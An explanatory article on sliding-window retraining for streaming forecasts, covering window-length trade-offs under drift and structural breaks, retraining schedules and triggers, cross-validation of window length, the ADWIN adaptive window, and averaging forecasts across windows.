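# Sliding-window retraining for streaming forecasts: choosing the window, deciding when to retrain, and avoiding reactions to noise

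## How a forecaster that retrains on a sliding window works

Many organisations forecast the same quantity repeatedly. A retailer predicts next week's sales of each product, a grid operator predicts tomorrow's electricity demand, and a central bank predicts inflation six months ahead. Once the true value is known, the forecaster has one more observation to learn from. Sliding-window retraining is one of the simplest ways to use these observations. The forecaster fits a model to the most recent n observations, forecasts with it for a while, then refits it to the n observations that are most recent by then, leaving out the older ones.

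A sliding-window forecaster discards old data because the process that generates the data changes. When shoppers' habits shift, a sensor wears out, or a government alters its policy, a model fitted to old data no longer describes the process. Econometricians treat this problem as forecasting under structural breaks, and computer scientists treat it as learning under concept drift. Quality engineers developed the control charts of statistical process control for much the same purpose, to tell whether a production line has gone wrong or is only showing its usual variation.

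Noise is the part of each observation that no model could have predicted, so even a perfectly current model makes errors, sometimes large ones. A forecaster that refits after each error can end up less accurate than one that never refits.

### A level plus noise

The simplest series that shows the whole problem is

y_t = μ_t + ε_t

where y_t is the observation at time t, μ_t is a level that nobody observes directly, and ε_t is noise with mean zero and variance σ² = 1. The forecaster predicts the next value by the mean of the last n values. The level can behave in three ways. It may stay constant. It may take a random step every period, μ_t = μ_{t−1} + η_t, where the steps η_t have mean zero and variance q. Or it may sit still, jump once by an amount δ, and stay at its new value.

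Econometricians call this a location model. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2010), in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, used a location model whose level breaks at random times to compare the performance of rolling averages and full-history averages. Rolling averages are also used in practice. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, takes the mean of the previous twenty years as the benchmark forecast of the US equity premium (the extra return on shares over safe assets), because it can follow a slowly changing mean without a theory of why it changes.

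### One turn of the loop

Suppose n = 5, which is too short for most purposes but easy to follow, and the last five values are 9.2, 10.9, 10.4, 8.8 and 10.7. The forecast is their mean, 10.0. The average squared distance of the five values from 10.0 is 0.71. This is the training error, the model's average loss on the data it was fitted to.

The true value turns out to be 12.1. The live error, which is the loss on a forecast made before the true value was known, is (12.1 − 10.0)² = 4.41. The forecaster records this error and slides the window, adding 12.1 and dropping 9.2. It then decides whether to refit. If it does, the next forecast is the mean of the five values now in the window, 10.58; otherwise the forecast stays at 10.0. The difference of 0.58 is (12.1 − 9.2)/5, so dropping a value can move the forecast just as adding one can.

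*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes the same loop for machine learning in general. They call its steps predict, diagnose and update, and allow the forecaster to keep the current model at any step. They also require each pass through the loop to take less time than the gap between observations and to use a fixed amount of memory. A sliding window of constant length keeps the stored data within such a memory limit.

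### Fresh inputs, old parameters

Updating a model's inputs is different from retraining it. This distinction matters for almost every model larger than the mean of the last n values, which has one parameter and no inputs. For example, suppose a model predicts tomorrow's value from today's as a + b·y_t. When a new observation arrives, the forecaster can use it as y_t and keep a and b the same, which updates only the input. Retraining means estimating a and b again on the current window.

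The forecasting library mlforecast, from the company Nixtla, has a function called update() that adds new data without retraining the model. It appends the new values, recalculates the lags (earlier values of the series that serve as inputs) and the calendar features, and keeps the parameters fixed. Nixtla's tutorial fits a model made of decision trees to 36 months of data ending in May 1994. When the June value, 1,920, arrives, the model uses it as the latest lag to forecast July onwards. Nixtla calls this incremental learning, although the trees don't change. A 2014 post on Hyndsight, the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog, gives code that does the same with an ARIMA model, a standard linear model of a series' own past. The code estimates the model once on data up to the end of 1989, then runs it over the later data to make one-step forecasts.

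Refreshing the inputs takes little compute and works well while the fitted relationship holds. With b close to 1, the forecast follows the level as it moves. If a and b are out of date, however, refreshing only puts new inputs into a wrong formula. The mean forecaster has no inputs to refresh and can follow a moving level only by refitting, which makes it a clean test of retraining. Online learning falls between refreshing and refitting, since it adjusts the parameters slightly after each observation.

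### Which data, and when

At time t, a sliding window of length n holds observations t − n + 1 to t, while an expanding window holds every observation up to t. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, call these the rolling and recursive schemes, and also describe a fixed scheme, in which the forecaster estimates the model once on an initial sample. Shortening a sliding window lets the forecaster adapt to change faster but averages out less noise. When data are scarce, dropping any observations hurts the forecast. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, used an expanding window for tests on retail sales because the weekly series were short, and reports that most practitioners do the same.

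The choice of when to refit is separate. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write it as a string of zeros and ones, one digit per time step, with a 1 wherever the forecaster retrains. Forecasts always come from the model of the latest 1. Four policies cover most of what people do:

| Policy | When the parameters change | Ten steps as a string |
|---|---|---|
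| Retrain at every observation | always | 1111111111 |
| Retrain on a fixed schedule | after every r new observations (here r = 5) | 0000100001 |
| Retrain on a trigger | when a statistic of the errors crosses a threshold | for example 0001000000 |
| Never retrain | only at the initial fit | 0000000000 |

Only the trigger needs the errors; the forecaster can write down the other three strings in advance. Zanotti uses r for the number of new observations between refits, so r = 1 means continuous retraining. In practice, "continuous" is used loosely. Zanotti's most frequent schedule for daily sales data was weekly, since companies seldom retrain a large model every day. For models of single series, Spiliotis and Petropoulos, in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, say it is normal to choose the model's form and re-estimate its parameters at every review, but argue that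 much of this effort may be unnecessary. Regol and colleagues object that the usual detectors ignore the cost of refitting and so trigger far too many refits when that cost is high.

These policies can also be combined. Nixtla recommends refreshing the inputs whenever new data arrive, refitting every quarter or half-year, and adding an unscheduled refit if accuracy falls below a set limit.

To compare the policies, suppose the mean forecaster has a window of n = 20 and the level jumps by δ. If it never retrains, its average error stays at δ. If it retrains at every observation, its average error starts at δ, falls to 19δ/20 once the first new value enters the window, and reaches zero after twenty. If it retrains on a schedule of r = 7, the error falls in steps of up to 7δ/20. If a trigger fires six observations after the jump, the window still holds fourteen values from the old level, so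 the refit removes only 30% of the error. A trigger therefore helps little after a jump unless the forecaster also shortens the window or keeps refitting.

### What can change

Drift is a change over time in the process that produces the data, which Gama and colleagues define as a difference in the joint distribution of the inputs X and the target y between two points in time. Drift can be sudden, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that is calibrated differently. Econometricians call a sudden change that lasts a break, and the jump by δ is an example. Gradual drift spreads over many observations, as the random steps of variance q do. Gama and colleagues divide it into two kinds: a sensor that slowly wears out passes through intermediate states, whereas a reader whose interest moves from houses to holiday homes may go back and forth between the two for a while. Drift can also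 recur, as fashions do. A sliding window handles recurring drift badly because the forecaster has deleted the data that described the old pattern by the time it returns.

Speed matters less for the decision to retrain than *what* has changed. Rossi works through a case with one input, y_t = β·x_{t−1} + ε_t, and a forecaster who ignores x and always predicts zero. The expected squared error is then

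σ_ε² + β²σ_x²

that is, the variance of the noise plus the squared coefficient times the variance of the input. Put β = 0.5 and both variances at 1, and the error is 1.25. It rises to 2 if the relationship strengthens to β = 1. It also rises to 2 if the relationship stays put and the variance of the input goes from 1 to 4, or if nothing moves except the noise variance, from 1 to 1.75. The error record looks the same in all three cases. After a changed relationship or changed inputs, a new model that uses x would bring the error back down to 1. After the change in noise the best possible model still has an error of 1.75, and using x gains exactly as much as it would have gained before.

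Giacomini and Rossi conclude that under a symmetric loss such as squared error, the best point forecast does not depend on the noise variance, so larger errors alone do not require a change to the model. If the forecaster also publishes a range around the forecast, though, a rise in noise variance makes that range too narrow. Gama and colleagues call concept drift "real" when the distribution of y given X changes and "virtual" when the distribution of X changes. By that definition, a rise in noise variance is real drift, even though it leaves the best point forecast unchanged.

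Errors can also hold steady while the model goes out of date. Suppose β rises from 0 to 0.5 while the noise variance falls from 1 to 0.75, and the variance of the input x stays at 1. A forecaster that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of 1 before and after the change, but a model that uses x could now reach 0.75. Rossi concludes that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change, and advises testing the forecasts rather than the parameters. That advice has a limitation for deciding when to retrain, because steady errors do not prove that the current model is as good as a new one would be.

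### Forecasts that reach further ahead

So far the true value has arrived one step after the forecast. When a forecast covers h steps, the last true value arrives h steps later. Zhao and Shen (2024), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, give the example of a forecaster that predicts the values at times 6, 7 and 8 from time 5 and cannot score the whole forecast until time 8. *When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (2026) gives the general rule that a forecast made at time s can be fully scored at time t only if s + h ≤ t. A forecaster that issues a new forecast at every step therefore always has h forecasts that it cannot yet fully score.

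This delay slows learning as well as scoring. A model that predicts all h values at once needs complete examples to train on, and the newest complete example is h steps old. Zhao and Shen measured the effect with three neural forecasting models on five data sets, at horizons of 24, 48 and 96 steps. One version updated the model on the latest complete example. The other used the example from one step ago, as if all its true values had already arrived. The first version's squared error was 107% higher on average, and the gap tended to widen with the horizon. Zhao and Shen attribute the gap to drift during the delay. Drift surely explains some of it, but the second version trains on a window of future values that shares all but one of its h values with the window it must predict next, so part of the gap comes from leaked answers.

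Tests that artificially lengthened the delay before true values arrive give more direct evidence. In *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026), accuracy worsened as this delay grew from one step to twice the forecast horizon, even though current inputs were always available immediately. Some methods try to recover part of the lost accuracy by learning from forecasts whose true values have only partly arrived. *Unmix Drift* (2026) describes several such methods, all of which may use only the information available at the time of each update.

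The mean forecaster avoids part of this delay, because every value up to time t enters the average immediately, whatever the horizon. Its errors still arrive late, and by the time one does, a wandering level has taken h more random steps, with a total variance of hq. The forecasts also overlap, so one odd value can look like a run of bad forecasts. With h = 3, for example, an odd value at time 8 causes errors in the forecasts from times 5, 6 and 7. Long horizons are common in business. Zanotti's daily sales forecasts reach 28 days ahead, so on a weekly schedule the model has been refit three more times before the first forecast's full error is known.

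### Drift or chance

In the earlier example, the forecast was 10.0 and the observed value was 12.1. That error of 2.1 could occur whether the level is still 10 or has jumped to 12. If it is still 10, the miss was noise, and the refit moved a correct forecast to 10.58 for no reason. If it has jumped, the refit moved the forecast in the right direction but not far enough.

That one error is weak evidence that the level has changed. Suppose the noise is normally distributed, the forecaster knows that the level has been 10, and a jump of δ = 2 comes about once in 200 observations. Noise alone produces a miss of 2.1 or more about seven times in 200 observations, while the first observation after a jump produces one a little under half the time. So when such a miss occurs, the probability that the level has just jumped is only about 6%. A single error is even less useful for detecting gradual drift.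 At q = 0.01, the level typically moves by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation per step, which is too little to detect from any one miss, but over 100 steps it typically moves by a full standard deviation.

Later observations distinguish drift from chance. After a jump, the errors of an unchanged model keep leaning to the same side, whereas after a chance outlier they scatter around zero again. Gama and colleagues want a forecaster to detect drift as soon as possible and also to be robust to noise, but these goals conflict because telling drift from noise requires more observations. Any threshold on the errors sets a tradeoff between false alarms and detection delay, and at horizon h the forecaster waits up to h more steps before even the first of those errors is available.

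## Choosing a fixed window length

One or two errors are not enough to tell drift from chance, so many forecasters fix the window length n in advance. In the running example, the noise left in the window mean and the error from old levels both have simple formulas, and the best n minimizes their sum.

### A wandering level

Suppose the level takes a random step of variance q every period. The next observation contains noise of variance σ² that no forecast can predict, so the goal is to minimise the excess squared error, which is the expected squared error minus σ².

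Part of the excess is leftover noise, since the mean of n values still carries noise of variance σ²/n. The rest is lag. The window mean estimates the average level over the window, but the forecaster needs the next level. No value in the window contains the step from the present period to the next, so the forecast misses all of it. Only the latest value contains the step before that, so the forecast misses a fraction (n − 1)/n of it, and so on back to a step of which it misses only 1/n. The steps are independent, so their variances add:

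q(1² + 2² + … + n²)/n² = q(n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n) ≈ qn/3

The excess is therefore about

σ²/n + qn/3

The sum is smallest where the two parts are equal, at n = σ√(3/q). With σ² = 1 and q = 0.0003, the best n is 100.

| Window n | Leftover noise | Lag | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.0025 | 0.0425 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
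| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.040 | 0.0425 |

A window half or twice the best length raises the total squared error from 1.020 to 1.025, or half a percent, so a rough choice is usually good enough. The best length also changes slowly with the speed of drift, shrinking tenfold only when the variance q rises a hundredfold. The horizon doesn't affect the best length, because the h − 1 extra steps of drift in a forecast h steps ahead add (h − 1)q to the error at every window length.

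*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) shows the same U-shape in a simulated economy with a moving coefficient. Estimates from 40 observations were erratic, estimates from 160 were smooth but reached the true value late, and 80 did best of the three. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, show that for a wandering level the best weights fade with age instead of cutting off sharply as a sliding window's do. They are almost exactly the weights of exponential smoothing, which shrinks the weight of each older value by a constant factor. In the example that factor is about 0.983 and the excess is 0.0175, only about 0.0025 less than the window's.

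### A single break

Now suppose the level sat still, jumped by δ, and has stayed at its new value for the last m observations. If the window is longer than m, a share (n − m)/n of its values comes from the old level, and the mean is off by δ times that share. The excess is

σ²/n + δ²((n − m)/n)²

When δ = 0.3 and m = 20, a forecaster who uses only the 20 post-break values has no bias and an excess of 0.050. A window of 28 includes eight pre-break values, but its excess is only 0.043, of which 0.036 is variance and 0.007 is squared bias.

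Old data help because the first few cost almost nothing. Adding one old value to the 20 new ones cuts the leftover noise by 0.0024 and adds a squared bias of only 0.0002. Each further old value saves less and costs more, and after the eighth the cost is larger. Setting the derivative of the excess to zero gives the share of old values in the best window:

(n − m)/n = σ²/(2δ²m)

In the example, the share is 28%. Pesaran and colleagues derive the same result and add that if the optimal amount of old data is more than exists, the forecaster should use all of it. At m = 20, this means using the whole record, however long, for any break smaller than about 0.16, which is why econometricians have built tests for whether a break is large enough to matter. Once δ exceeds σ by more than a few percent, even one old value makes the forecast worse.

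The best window changes as new observations arrive. The table assumes δ = 0.3 and a very long history at the old level.

| Observations since the break | Best window | Excess, post-break data only | Excess, best window | Excess, n = 28 | Excess, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all data | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 23 | 0.100 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 20 | 28 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
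| 50 | 56 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 106 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.010 |

Five observations after the break, there is so little new data that the forecaster does better by ignoring the break. The best window then shrinks, but never below 2σ²/δ², which is about 22 here, and later grows again. No fixed length does well throughout, so some forecasters average the forecasts of several windows, as in *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (2026), or use an algorithm such as ADWIN that changes the length as data arrive.

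### Regressions with a break

A regression with inputs has the same two kinds of error. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, study a regression that breaks once and write the expected squared error of the next forecast as

σ₂²(1 + B + E)

Here σ₂² is the noise variance after the break, B is the squared bias from old data, and E is the estimation variance, the error from fitting coefficients to a limited number of noisy observations. If the inputs are independent of the noise, B never falls as the window extends further back past the break. E shrinks with each added observation as long as the old data were no noisier than the new. If the old data were noisier, adding them can raise E too, and then it may be best to leave them all out.

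The best window therefore holds a larger share of old data when the break is small, when few observations have arrived since, and when the noise rose at the break. The table above shows the effect of few observations. With δ still at 0.3 and m at 20, the best window lengthens from 28 to 30 if the noise variance was 0.5 before the break and 1 after it. If the old variance was 2, the best window is the 20 new observations alone. So a change in noise affects how much old data should be used to estimate the best point forecast, even though it doesn't change that forecast.

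The condition on the inputs fails for a model that forecasts a series from its own past, and old data can be even more useful for such a model. Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, simulated series in which each value carries over a fraction of the previous one. Least squares underestimates that fraction in short samples. When the true value was 0.9, estimates from 10 observations were too low by 0.37 on average. Old data from a period when the fraction was larger raise the estimate and cancel part of this bias. When the fraction fell from 0.9 to 0.6, adding three pre-break observations gave the smallest bias, even with 100 post-break observations available. Adding old data can therefore reduce both bias and variance, which Pesaran and Timmermann think is a likely reason why expanding windows are so hard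 to beat in practice.

*Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems* (Nocciola, 2019) extends the result to groups of series that move together in the long run. In one simulation with 10 post-break observations, adding five pre-break observations made the forecasts worse than adding none, but adding 20 made them better, and adding all 100 was best. A search that lengthens the window step by step and stops when the error first rises would have stopped too early.

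### How many observations a model needs

The mean forecaster estimates one parameter. For larger models, Pesaran and Timmermann set a minimum window of at least two to three times the number of parameters. Shorter windows risk overfitting. When the window holds exactly as many observations as the model has coefficients, least squares fits every point perfectly, including the noise.

The minimum only protects against wild forecasts. With p normally distributed inputs of mean zero and no drift, least squares has an excess error of σ²·p/(n − p − 1). For ten inputs and σ² = 1, this is 1.11 at n = 20 and 0.53 at n = 30, so the excess at the recommended minimum is still about 50% to 110% of the noise variance. At n = 100 it is 0.11.

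Whether a larger model needs a longer window depends on how many of its parameters drift. If the inputs have variance 1 and the coefficients take random steps whose variances sum to Q, the excess is roughly pσ²/n + Qn/3, and the best n is σ√(3p/Q). Suppose one of ten coefficients drifts with variance 0.0003 and the rest stay constant. The best window is then about 316 and the excess is 0.063. If all ten drift at that rate, the best window is 100, the same as for the mean, but the excess is 0.2.

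The same trade-off applies to neural networks, but this arithmetic does not, because they often have far more parameters than the window has observations and start from weights learned earlier. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compares training windows from 100 to 2,000 observations for a pre-trained network that detects anomalies in a stream. Window length made little difference before the data drifted. Afterwards, the network adapted faster with a window of 100 but ended up more accurate with a window of 2,000.

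Seasonal cycles restrict the choice further. Suppose a shop's daily sales run 1 below their average level on weekdays and 2.5 above it on weekends. A 10-day window holds one full week, which averages out to the level, plus three extra days. If the extra days are Friday to Sunday, the mean is 0.4 too high, and if they are Tuesday to Thursday, it is 0.3 too low. The estimated level therefore rises and falls every week even though the true level is constant. A window of 14 days, or any other whole number of weeks, avoids this problem.

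The forecaster also has to estimate the seasonal pattern. A separate mean for each day of the week adds up to seven parameters, each estimated from only a seventh of the window. By the rule of two to three observations per parameter, a monthly pattern needs 24 to 36 months of data, and a pattern over the 52 weeks of the year needs two to three years. A smooth curve with a few parameters can replace the 52 means, but the window should still cover about a full year, because a rise from winter to summer looks the same as upward drift in six months of data. If the level changes much faster than that, one remedy is to estimate the seasonal pattern on a long window, subtract it, and estimate the level on a short one.

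### Comparing lengths on past forecasts

All these formulas need q, or δ and m, which the forecaster doesn't know. Using estimates in the formulas works less well than one might hope. For the wandering level, q equals the variance of the changes y_t − y_{t−1} plus twice the covariance of neighbouring changes. With σ² = 1, an estimate of that sum from 1,000 observations has a standard error of about 0.09, which is about 300 times the q in the example. For a break, Pesaran and colleagues find that an error in its date generally does more harm than an error in its size.

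Cross-validation avoids these estimates by comparing window lengths directly on past data. The forecaster chooses several candidate lengths and sets aside the most recent observations for testing. For each candidate n, the forecaster predicts each test observation with a model fitted to the latest n observations available at the time, then averages the squared errors. The candidate with the lowest average error becomes the window length, and the forecaster refits the model on the latest n observations. For forecasts h steps ahead, each fit must stop h steps before the value it forecasts, because the live forecaster would not have had later data.

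Pesaran and Timmermann tested a similar procedure that compares starting dates for the window instead of lengths. They set aside the last 25% of the sample for the comparison and required at least 10% for fitting. Their simulated samples had 100 observations, and they measured squared error as a ratio to that of a model fitted to all the data. When the series' dependence on its own last value dropped from 0.9 to 0.7 halfway through, cross-validation without any estimate of the break date had a ratio of 0.623. Estimating the date and using only later data gave 0.630, and also estimating the break size to add the theoretically best amount of old data gave 0.640. There is a trade-off between using more data and using only recent data, but the estimates of the break were too inaccurate to exploit it.

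Cross-validation also had an error 3.2% higher than that of a model fitted to all the data when there was no break. It did badly when a large break came 25 observations before the end, scoring 0.559 against 0.400 for the estimated post-break window. Because it set aside 25 observations and needed 10 for fitting, every candidate window had at least about 36 observations and so included data from before the break. A version that compares sliding windows of different lengths can try shorter ones, but it would still evaluate them on data starting around the time of the break.

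### Parameters that change smoothly

In many series, relationships shift gradually, without a clear break. For these, Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, choose the window to suit the current forecast rather than the average of past forecasts. They first test whether the parameters are constant and use the whole sample if the test does not reject this. Otherwise, they choose a long pilot window by Pesaran and Timmermann's cross-validation and fit a regression on it that lets each parameter change linearly over time. The end of each fitted line estimates that parameter's current value. They then compute the ordinary forecast from each candidate window and choose the window whose forecast is closest to the pilot forecast.

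For the mean forecaster, this means fitting a straight line to the pilot window. If the line ends at 10.40 and the means of the last 20, 40 and 80 values are 10.55, 10.37 and 10.21, the method selects a window of 40, whose mean is closest. The line would be a poor forecast unless the pilot window is long, because the end of a fitted line has about four times the noise variance of a mean over the same data. The comparison also uses only one point in time, so a short window can be selected because its noisy mean happens to fall near the end of the line.

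The candidate windows range from 1.5 to 4 times T^(2/3), where T is the sample size, with a floor of 20 observations. At T = 100 that is about 32 to 86. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) extends the method to models that first condense many series into a few common factors, and it explains where the exponent 2/3 comes from. With a window of R observations, the error in the parameters is of order 1/√R + R/T, where the first term comes from noise and the second from drift. Balancing the two terms makes the best R proportional to T^(2/3). The theory assumes that the parameters trace the same curve over the whole sample however large T is, so a larger T means slower drift per observation. Finding ten more years of old records does not slow the drift, so it is not a reason to lengthen the window.

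Halkiewicz (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, arrives at the same power for a different window, the number of recent forecast errors used to set the width of a range around the forecast. On six real series and 93 from the M4 forecasting competition, the estimated power was 0.61, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.81. Using only recent errors beat using the full history in 86% of comparisons.

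Inoue and colleagues tested their method on US output growth and inflation, forecasting 1984 to 2014 from quarterly data, against a fixed window of 40 quarters. For output growth it often did better, reducing root mean squared error by 1.3% to 7.7%. For inflation it hardly beat the fixed window, especially at short horizons. They attribute the difference to parameter stability, since tests found changing parameters in the output models but not in the inflation models. That explanation is incomplete, because with stable parameters the method should have used the whole sample and beaten the 40-quarter window by averaging out more noise. The method also did less well in the recession of 2007 to 2009, which included an outlier. They expect worse results in models with many predictors, because one window has to serve all the parameters.

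### Overfitting the window length

Choosing the length of the validation period involves the same trade-off as choosing the window length. Pesaran and Timmermann note that a long period can favour a window that did well in the distant past, while a short one makes the ranking of windows too random. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) therefore proposes choosing the validation period adaptively as well.

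In the running example, noise can easily change how the windows rank. With q = 0.0003, a window of 100 has an excess of 0.020 and a window of 50 has 0.025. Their forecasts typically differ by about 0.11, and noise in the true values turns that gap into a random difference in squared error of about 0.22 per forecast. Averaged over 100 validation forecasts, the random difference has a standard error of 0.022, more than four times the true difference of 0.005. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 takes about 2,000 forecasts, and drift may well have changed speed by then. Picking 50 over 100 does little damage, as the first table showed. Picking 10 does more, with an excess of 0.10. A window of 10 can also score better than 100 by chance, because its true disadvantage is 0.08 and the standard error over 100 forecasts is at least 0.06.

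The more window lengths a forecaster compares, the more likely it is that the best one won partly by luck. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn that repeating a forecast test across window sizes can create this problem, known as data snooping. The winning window's validation error is therefore too optimistic, and the forecaster needs later data to measure its accuracy.

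A short list of candidates reduces the risk with little loss of accuracy. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) sets a minimum length, because very short windows give unstable estimates, and spaces the candidates more widely as they get longer, with steps of 100 beyond 1,000 observations. For the wandering level, it is enough to make each candidate about 1.5 times as long as the previous one, such as 20, 30, 45, 68, 100 and 150. If the best length lies within the list's range, at least one candidate has an excess within about 2% of the smallest possible.

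## Windows that adjust their own length

No fixed length suits both a stable level and a recent break, so an adaptive window grows while the data look stable and shrinks when they do not. A widely used example is ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007. It works on any stream of numbers, so a forecaster can feed it the observations and use the window's mean as the forecast, or feed it a model's errors and take any shrinking of the window as an alarm.

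### How ADWIN cuts the window

Each time a value arrives, ADWIN adds it to the window and tries every way of splitting the window into an older part of n₀ values and a newer part of n₁. If the two means differ by more than a cut value at any split, it drops the oldest values and tests again, until no split exceeds its cut. The cut is

ε = R · √( ½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/α) )

Here n = n₀ + n₁ is the window length, and R is the width of a range that contains every possible value. The forecaster chooses α, a number between 0 and 1 that limits false alarms. Bifet and Gavaldà call it δ, the letter used above for the size of a jump. The term 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ raises the cut when either part is short, because a mean of few values varies a lot. The logarithm raises the cut slowly as the window grows, because a longer window has more splits and so more chances of a false alarm.

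The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the mean of independent, bounded values can stray from its expected value. If nothing has changed, any one split exceeds the cut with probability at most α/(2n), and the window has fewer than n splits. Bifet and Gavaldà later restated the formula in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams* with ¼ in place of ½, which makes the cut smaller by a factor of √2. The inequality then bounds the probability for each split only by √(α/n). For a window of 1,000 values and α = 0.05, these bounds add up to about 7, which is no limit on a probability, so the guarantee holds with ½ but not with ¼.

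Suppose the level jumps from 10 to 12, the noise variance is 1, and all values lie between 5 and 15, so R = 10. With α = 0.05, 300 old values and 100 new ones, the cut is

10 · √( ½ · (1/300 + 1/100) · ln(32,000) ) = 2.63

The means differ by about 2, which is below ADWIN's threshold for cutting the window, so it keeps all 400 values. Their mean is 10.5, although the level is 12. The threshold falls to 2.0 only after about 240 new values.

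ADWIN is this slow because Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of the values and ignores their variance. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 rarely comes near the ends of a range of 10, but the formula allows for values that always sit at one end or the other. The 2007 paper therefore also gives a cut for practical use, which relies on a normal approximation and the variance s² of the values in the window:

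√(2s²vL) + ⅔RvL, with v = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and L = ln(2n/α)

With this cut, ADWIN would notice the same jump after a little over 60 new values.

### What the guarantees cover

Bifet and Gavaldà prove two statements about the Hoeffding cut, and both hold at each time step:

- If the expected value has been constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at this step is at most α.
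- If at some split the expected values of the two parts differ by more than 2ε, then with probability at least 1 − α ADWIN shrinks the window to the newer part or to something shorter.

The limit on false alarms applies to each step separately, so a long stable stream can still produce many. With α = 0.05, the guarantee allows an average of up to 50 in 1,000 steps. A forecaster who wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in 10,000 steps needs α = 0.000005. This raises the cut in the example only from 2.63 to 3.61, because α appears inside a logarithm.

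The actual false alarm rate depends on the data. In the example, the cut of 2.63 is about 23 standard errors of the difference between the means, so noise alone will almost never reach it. If the values are zeros and ones with equal probability, such as a record of whether a classifier was right, the cut for the same split is 4.6 standard errors.

ADWIN guarantees detection only when the jump is at least twice the cut threshold. With only 300 old values, the threshold in the example never falls below about 1.5, however many new values arrive, so the guarantee requires a jump of at least about 3. It doesn't cover a jump of 2, although ADWIN will usually detect one.

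Both proofs require bounded, independent values, and raw forecast errors often break both conditions. Squared errors have no upper limit, so the forecaster must cap them before choosing R. Errors are also correlated when forecasts overlap, or when the model misses a pattern that lasts for several steps. For example, if a stream of zeros and ones repeats its last value nine times out of ten, its averages vary about three times as much as those of independent values, so the cut of 4.6 standard errors is equivalent to only about 1.5. The 300/100 split alone would then exceed the cut about one time in eight with no change in the stream.

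*The Window Dilemma* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the choice of data determines which drifts a detector can find. For example, comparing the last two days of a shop's sales with the five before them shows a jump every weekend, but comparing whole weeks does not. In the paper's experiments, the type of classifier often mattered more than whether it reacted to drift.

### Storing the window in buckets

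Testing every split of a window of a million values at each step would be slow, so ADWIN groups the values into a list of buckets and stores only each bucket's count and sum (plus its variance, for the variance-based cut). Each new value starts as a bucket of one. When there are too many buckets of one size, ADWIN merges the two oldest into a bucket twice as large, which may trigger another merge at the next size up.

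For example, if ADWIN allows at most two buckets of each size, the third value triggers a merge that leaves buckets of 2 and 1. After the sixth value, the buckets are 2, 2, 1 and 1. The seventh value adds a third bucket of 1, so the two oldest buckets of 1 merge. That makes a third bucket of 2, so the two oldest buckets of 2 also merge, leaving buckets of 4, 2 and 1. ADWIN tests only the splits between buckets, which here compare the oldest 4 values with the newest 3 and the oldest 6 with the newest 1, and it discards whole buckets.

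Memory and time per value therefore grow with the logarithm of the window's length. With up to five buckets of each size, a common setting, a million values fit in about 90 buckets. In exchange, ADWIN can place a break only at the edge of a bucket. Recent buckets are small, so the error is at most about a quarter of the number of values since the break. The saving applies only to the mean and variance, so a forecaster who wants to refit a regression on the window ADWIN chooses must still store the raw data.

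### Averaging over many windows

A forecaster can also avoid choosing a single window length. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, fit the same model to windows of many lengths, all ending at the present, and average the forecasts with equal weights.

Suppose a record holds 100 observations and the level jumped by δ just before the last 20. The forecaster averages the means of the last 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 observations. Old values make up 0, 50, 67, 75 and 80% of these windows. The bias of each mean is δ times its share of old values, so the average has a bias of 0.54δ, compared with 0.8δ for the full window. Averaging reduces the bias for any break date inside the record, because a shorter window never holds a larger share of old values than a longer one. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to estimate when the break occurred.

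Averaging the five forecasts adds some noise. They share most of their data, so their errors do not cancel, and the remaining noise is 0.015, compared with 0.010 for the full window. The table gives the excess squared error.

| Size of jump δ | All 100 values | Last 20 values | Average of five windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| 0.3 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.050 | 0.311 |
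| 2 | 2.570 | 0.050 | 1.196 |

At δ = 0.3 the average beats the best single window, which had 28 observations and gave 0.043 in the previous section. It can do so because it gives newer values more weight. Each of the newest 20 values is in all five windows and gets a weight of 0.023, while each of the oldest 20 is in one window and gets 0.002. The average does worse than the full window for jumps below about 0.13, and worse than the post-break window for jumps above about 0.34.

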